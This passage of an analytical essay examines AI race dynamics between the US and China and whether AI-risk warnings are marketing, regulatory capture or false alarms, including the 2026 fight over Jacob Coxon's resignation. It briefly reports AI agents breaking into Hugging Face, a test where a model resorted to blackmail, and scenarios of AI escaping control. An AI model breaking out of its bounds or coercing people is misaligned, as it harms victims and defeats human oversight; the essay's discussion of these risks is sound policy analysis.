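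The example also treats the two developers as equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a more detailed model, in which one state lags behind another. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and nearly level, the laggard skimps on safety to try to gain an advantage. Race talk increases hostility, so it would do the most harm between close competitors, where hostility can lead the laggard to take that risk.

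The example leaves out everyone outside the two companies, although a serious accident would mostly hurt other people. Its rules are also fixed, whereas in reality a government could fine a company for racing. At a risk of 30%, a fine of more than 40 would remove the gain from breaking an agreement. Such a fine could work for two companies in California, but no court could make the United States or China pay it.

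Players in a simulation called Intelligence Rising have found cooperation difficult too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the impressions of three people who had run 43 games, in which participants played governments and AI companies. The companies usually raced, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. But the designers had built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so its results are weak evidence of how likely a race is.

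### Is China racing?

Talk of a race could be harmless if the United States and China were already developing AI as fast as they could. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is. They see no clear sign, at least in public, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

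Chinese policy documents fit this view. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention general AI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions it only cautiously. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt to build general AI would require. The heads of DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies say they want to build it, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

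This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for several of their claims about China. Public documents can also mislead by omission. The United States, for example, didn't announce its atomic bomb project in 1942. Still, a secret AI project would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide for long.

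China has its own version of the argument against rules. Abiri notes that President Xi Jinping has called for China to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and that in 2023 China dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI. The final rules still required security assessments and loyalty to "core socialist values", so this was hardly deregulation in the American sense. Abiri concedes that the evidence about the government's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials don't debate policy in public.

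### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American politicians kept citing rivalry as an argument against restraint in 2026, even as AI executives called for a slower pace. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, in a remark reported that September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Earlier in the year, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. An advocate who works with Chinese scientists therefore risks having people attack her loyalty as well as her argument.

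Talk of an AI race in one country can also weaken safety advocates in the other. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just as the United States published its AI plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it shows how American talk of a race could help make China the opponent that Americans describe.

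Chinese officials have talked about both rivalry and danger. At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. That November, China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to master advanced chips and warned in the same session of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

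The two governments have also begun to discuss the danger with each other. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The breach at Hugging Face may have made the incident channel seem more urgent, but it can't be the only reason for the talks, because the two governments were already considering them in the spring. The agreement doesn't bind either country to slow down.

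The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race for superintelligence. Rivalry seems to have defeated some safety rules without stopping trade or diplomacy. The warnings and incidents of 2026 therefore haven't clearly sped up the race, though they haven't stopped people from using China as an argument against regulation.

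Some scholars think a faster race might even be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge one another. Faster development would shorten that period. But it would leave less time to learn how to control the systems, so her argument is more persuasive to people who fear war than to those who fear losing control of AI.

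### When governments believe the warning

Rendall and colleagues think a race threatens the United States in three ways: the country could lose, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first, even at some risk of nuclear war. For now, they consider such an attack unlikely, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same disbelief leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control.

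A warning that overcame this disbelief and convinced officials that superintelligence was possible would give them more reason to be careful with their own country's AI, but also more reason to fear China's. It could therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. Publicising ordinary product failures is unlikely to have this effect, because a story about a dangerous chatbot doesn't give officials a reason to attack another country's data centres.

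Some people have used the danger of losing control as an argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. A country that was eighteen months ahead could spend a year making its AI safe and still come first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because China might attack before the United States finished, and an American leader might use superintelligence to become a dictator at home. The plan also assumes that the United States would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. If Abiri's figures are a guide, the United States may not have much of a lead.

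Rendall and colleagues would prefer the United States to share what it learns about safety, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. This could make an accident less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. Similarly, if an AI developer's agents escaped and broke into another company, the developer could publish a better way to contain them but withhold the details of the break-in. Chinese developers could then copy the fix without learning much about how to build agents that are better at hacking.

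## Do the warnings discredit the people who give them?

A warning about AI can slow a race or help pass a law only if people believe whoever gives it. Critics argue that the warnings are advertising, that they help large companies obtain rules their smaller rivals can't afford, or that people who keep predicting disasters no longer deserve attention. In September 2026, all three arguments were used in a political fight over a young researcher's resignation.

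### Is the danger a sales pitch?

The same ability can make an AI model both dangerous and useful. A model that finds flaws in computer systems could help criminals or a security team, so a developer that warns about its model is also telling customers how good it is. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) calls the companies' talk of extinction "self-flattery" and suggests that it attracts investors to businesses that haven't found a way to make a profit. Its best evidence is that some warnings come with a sales pitch, such as Sam Altman's warning to energy utilities about an AI attack on the power grid, which he gave while promoting OpenAI's products to them.

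Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, adds that talk of future danger makes present harm look small. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against the present harms of automated decisions. He contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down its risks. Frightening people may be good marketing for AI even though other industries don't seem to have tried it, because a frightening AI model may well be a better one, whereas a reactor that melts down doesn't produce more electricity.

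In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander rejects both the marketing charge and the charge that companies want rules to protect them from competition. He first points out that people with no stake in the companies are worried too. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

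Second, some company leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, debated the danger at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate on safety. Alexander also thinks a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

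Alexander has long been close to the AI-safety movement and helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape control, so he isn't neutral. Some of his examples come from the same circle of friends and funders, which makes them less independent than they look in a list. But Hinton and the surveyed academics are outside that circle, and the 2013 debate is hard to explain as marketing.

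This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but a sincere warning can still sell a product. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it. On this view, journalists are partly at fault for treating anyone who builds AI as an authority on its dangers. A better test of a warning is to examine the argument for it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did so for 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and found many bold claims with little support. They collected the papers in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their review doesn't show how much the newer evidence has helped.

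### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve it instead of the public. If every developer of advanced AI had to pay $20 million a year for tests and audits, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of that revenue, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend half. The rule might make AI safer and still leave the large company with fewer competitors.

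The charge became more plausible in 2026 because the largest American companies faced cheaper competition from open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which anyone can download, run and modify. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, which supports open software, that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" for American companies to ask for a slower pace. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both believe that the companies' fears are partly genuine, so Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't rebut their criticism.

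*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, attacks a plan that Amodei published on 30 November. Under the plan, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the most advanced models, and the government could block any model it considered too dangerous. The article claims that Anthropic, its investors and their friends control the organisations that would do the testing. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, but there are real connections. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI-safety movement's largest donors, invested early in Anthropic, and a member of Anthropic's safety team moved to the evaluator METR in August 2026. A law could address this by barring anyone with a recent financial tie to a developer from auditing that developer or its competitors.

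The lobbying record is mostly evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 Transformer article by a writer who counts himself part of the safety community, described large technology companies spending heavily to prevent regulation. OpenAI had publicly called for rules while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped to draft California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed. That bill and its successor, SB 53, also applied only to the largest developers, so neither would have burdened a start-up. The charge fits proposals for licences or for limits on open-weight models much better than these bills.

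An AI company could also use warnings to support an ambitious plan that has no chance of passing. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, by a climate reporter, recalls that many oil companies backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against laws they disliked. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 suggests that it isn't doing this, since the bill had a very good chance of passing, although its requirements were light. A company's support for a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals would be stronger evidence. Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety, which could be expensive if competitors don't wait.

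### Alarms without a disaster

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. News outlets described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention. That August two Brown University graduate students published a similar model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

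OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and never said that disaster was certain. Later models did fill websites with spam and false news, so the fear was reasonable but a few years early. But someone who remembers only the headline may have learned that "too dangerous to release" describes something harmless. The best argument for the false-alarm charge is that each such episode reduces trust, and little may be left when a dangerous model does appear.

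Tornado warnings offer some support for this. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in recent decades were false alarms, but the share varied from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected, probably because people had become slower to take shelter.

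Research on hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996 two hurricanes threatened South Carolina within two months, and both came ashore further north. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents and found little sign that the first false alarm had made people less willing to leave for the second storm. Residents could see on the news that each hurricane was real and had hit somebody else, whereas people warned of a tornado that never forms get no such evidence of the danger.

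The warning about GPT-2 was more like the one about the tornado that never formed. The breach at Hugging Face is closer to the hurricane that hit the next state, because it did real damage and outsiders could examine it. Publicising failures like this may therefore protect the credibility of people who warn of worse ones, as long as they don't describe each failure as the start of the catastrophe.

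The more likely a forecaster said a disaster was, the more trust she should lose if it doesn't happen. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Suppose you think a forecaster who says 10% is equally likely to be right or to be warning about a risk that doesn't exist. If ten years pass safely, the chance that she was right should fall only from 50% to 47%, because a safe decade was likely either way. If she had said 80%, it should fall from 50% to 17%. A forecaster who stresses her uncertainty should therefore lose less trust, although the public may not make this distinction.

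### The attack on Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts on X that received more than 170 million views, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on AI.

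Coxon's financial interests were mixed. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, but still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejected the label "whistleblower" because he had revealed no secrets. He was reporting a common opinion inside the companies, so readers had to rely mostly on their trust in him.

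His critics therefore attacked him personally. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), on another conservative site, reported that three prominent AI-risk advocates had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes, and that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation set up by Moskovitz. One critic it quoted called the resignation the start of a public-relations operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Others claimed that Coxon was secretly helping Anthropic to hold back its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the first accusation. Althouse's blog post *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quoted the Washington Post as saying that people on the right had accused him, "with little evidence", of being a plant. Althouse regretted that the argument was turning into one between left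 and right.

The accusation that Coxon had outside help had better support. The news site Pirate Wires reported on 24 September that DEY., a communications firm that works for Yudkowsky, had tried to book an interview for Coxon the day after his announcement. That same day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he later acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post. He made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it.

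If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Fox was at best misleading. Its evidence is one email and two unnamed people, and its founder has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the report does not show that Coxon made up his warnings, and lists Timnit Gebru among DEY.'s clients. Gebru is a leading critic of talk about extinction, so the firm was not working for only one side.

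Even some hostile writers accepted that Coxon meant what he said. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called his fear heartfelt but thought an organised group had planned the publicity. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build general AI, so he has a stake in the argument too. Getting help with publicity is normal for someone who wants to be heard, and Coxon could probably have admitted it with little harm. Denying it gave his opponents a reason to discuss his honesty instead of his former employers' conduct.

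### Who pays for each side

The attackers also had backers. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling AI-safety advocates a cult, linking them to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups tied to the AI industry or the White House, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political fund it helps to finance.

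Johnston runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, so he was investigating his own opponents. Because he chose accounts that were already spreading the criticism, his collection can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. Some of the accounts had no ties that he knew of, and a few were on the left. A sudden rise in similar posts could be planned, or could come from many people reacting to the same news. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote fear of AI and deserve scepticism too.

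The money behind Leading the Future is better documented than any coordination. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the super PAC $25 million. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set it up. OpenAI says it doesn't fund or direct the super PAC and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. A Washington policy strategist quoted in the article says congressional staff still treat the super PAC's demands as OpenAI's. The journalist who writes Obsolete was promoting his book about AI at the time.

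Both sides have paid people to post. Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future, had a marketing agency offer influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The agency approached the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who described the campaign in WIRED. She and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two X accounts, one that mocked "doomers" and another that pretended to be a doomer and posted violent language. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the industry's supporters produced some of the extremism they complained about.

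On the safety side, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade universities, governments and other influential bodies that AI could threaten human existence. More recently, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. That gave critics who allege capture a better example to cite than Coxon's scholarship.

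Paying for attention also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told the newspaper that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped with "blackmail" in the title. It reached 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder". He based the change on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a viewer who learns that the "murder" took place in a fictional test scenario may trust the next video less.

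### Extreme activists and their moderate allies

Coxon's critics used "doomer" for everyone from people who want audits to people who want AI development halted. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have studied whether it helps or hurts the moderates. It could frighten away the moderates' potential supporters or make the moderates' demands look reasonable by comparison.

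*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first was a moderate group, which the researchers always described in the same way. They randomly varied whether the second group used peaceful tactics or radical ones, such as destroying property, and whether its aims were moderate or radical.

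People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. They saw the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. Earlier experiments by the same researchers had found that extreme protest reduces support for the group that carries it out, so the tactics that help the moderates also reduce support for the radicals.

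A British survey suggests that this can also happen outside an experiment. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other news could explain part of this small rise.

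The finding may not apply to AI. Most radical AI groups differ from moderate ones in their demands, such as a permanent halt, and the experiments found no benefit from radical demands. Participants also read clear descriptions of two separate groups, while few voters could tell the Future of Life Institute from ControlAI. A moderate group gains from the contrast only if people know it is a different group, and opponents have a reason to treat the groups as one. When someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in 2026, Lehane and others blamed the language of "doomers" in general.

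### Distrusting the messenger, supporting the policy

The public can lose trust in campaigners without withdrawing support for their cause. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, reported in 2022 that changing how a news story described protesters could make people like them less but did not reduce support for what they wanted. He found the same for protests about climate change, racial justice and abortion.

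Hypocrisy seems to do more harm. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked people to judge climate advocates with different personal carbon footprints. People found advocates who used a lot of energy at home less credible, and were less willing to support the policies they recommended. Most of this effect disappeared if the advocate had since reduced their footprint. By analogy, an executive who warns about AI while racing to build it could weaken support for regulation. A researcher who quits and gives up his shares could be more persuasive than the executive, and more persuasive than he was before he quit.

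The charges against AI-safety advocates should also affect support for rules differently. Someone who decides that companies exaggerate the danger to raise money may want to regulate them more strictly, because she now thinks they are dishonest. Someone who believes that the rules favour Anthropic has a direct reason to oppose them. Advocates therefore have more to fear from the charge of regulatory capture, and can answer it best by supporting rules that the largest companies dislike.

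In October 2026, about a month after the attacks on Coxon began, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans still supported stricter regulation of AI. That doesn't show that the attacks failed, because nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusted him less. Politicians may also react differently from voters. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money going to both camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

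The credibility of evidence depends much less on who presents it when others can check it. Coxon's critics could answer him by asking who had paid for his scholarship. That answer wouldn't work against a report of the breach at Hugging Face, because the victim, the company responsible and an outside evaluator had all described what happened.
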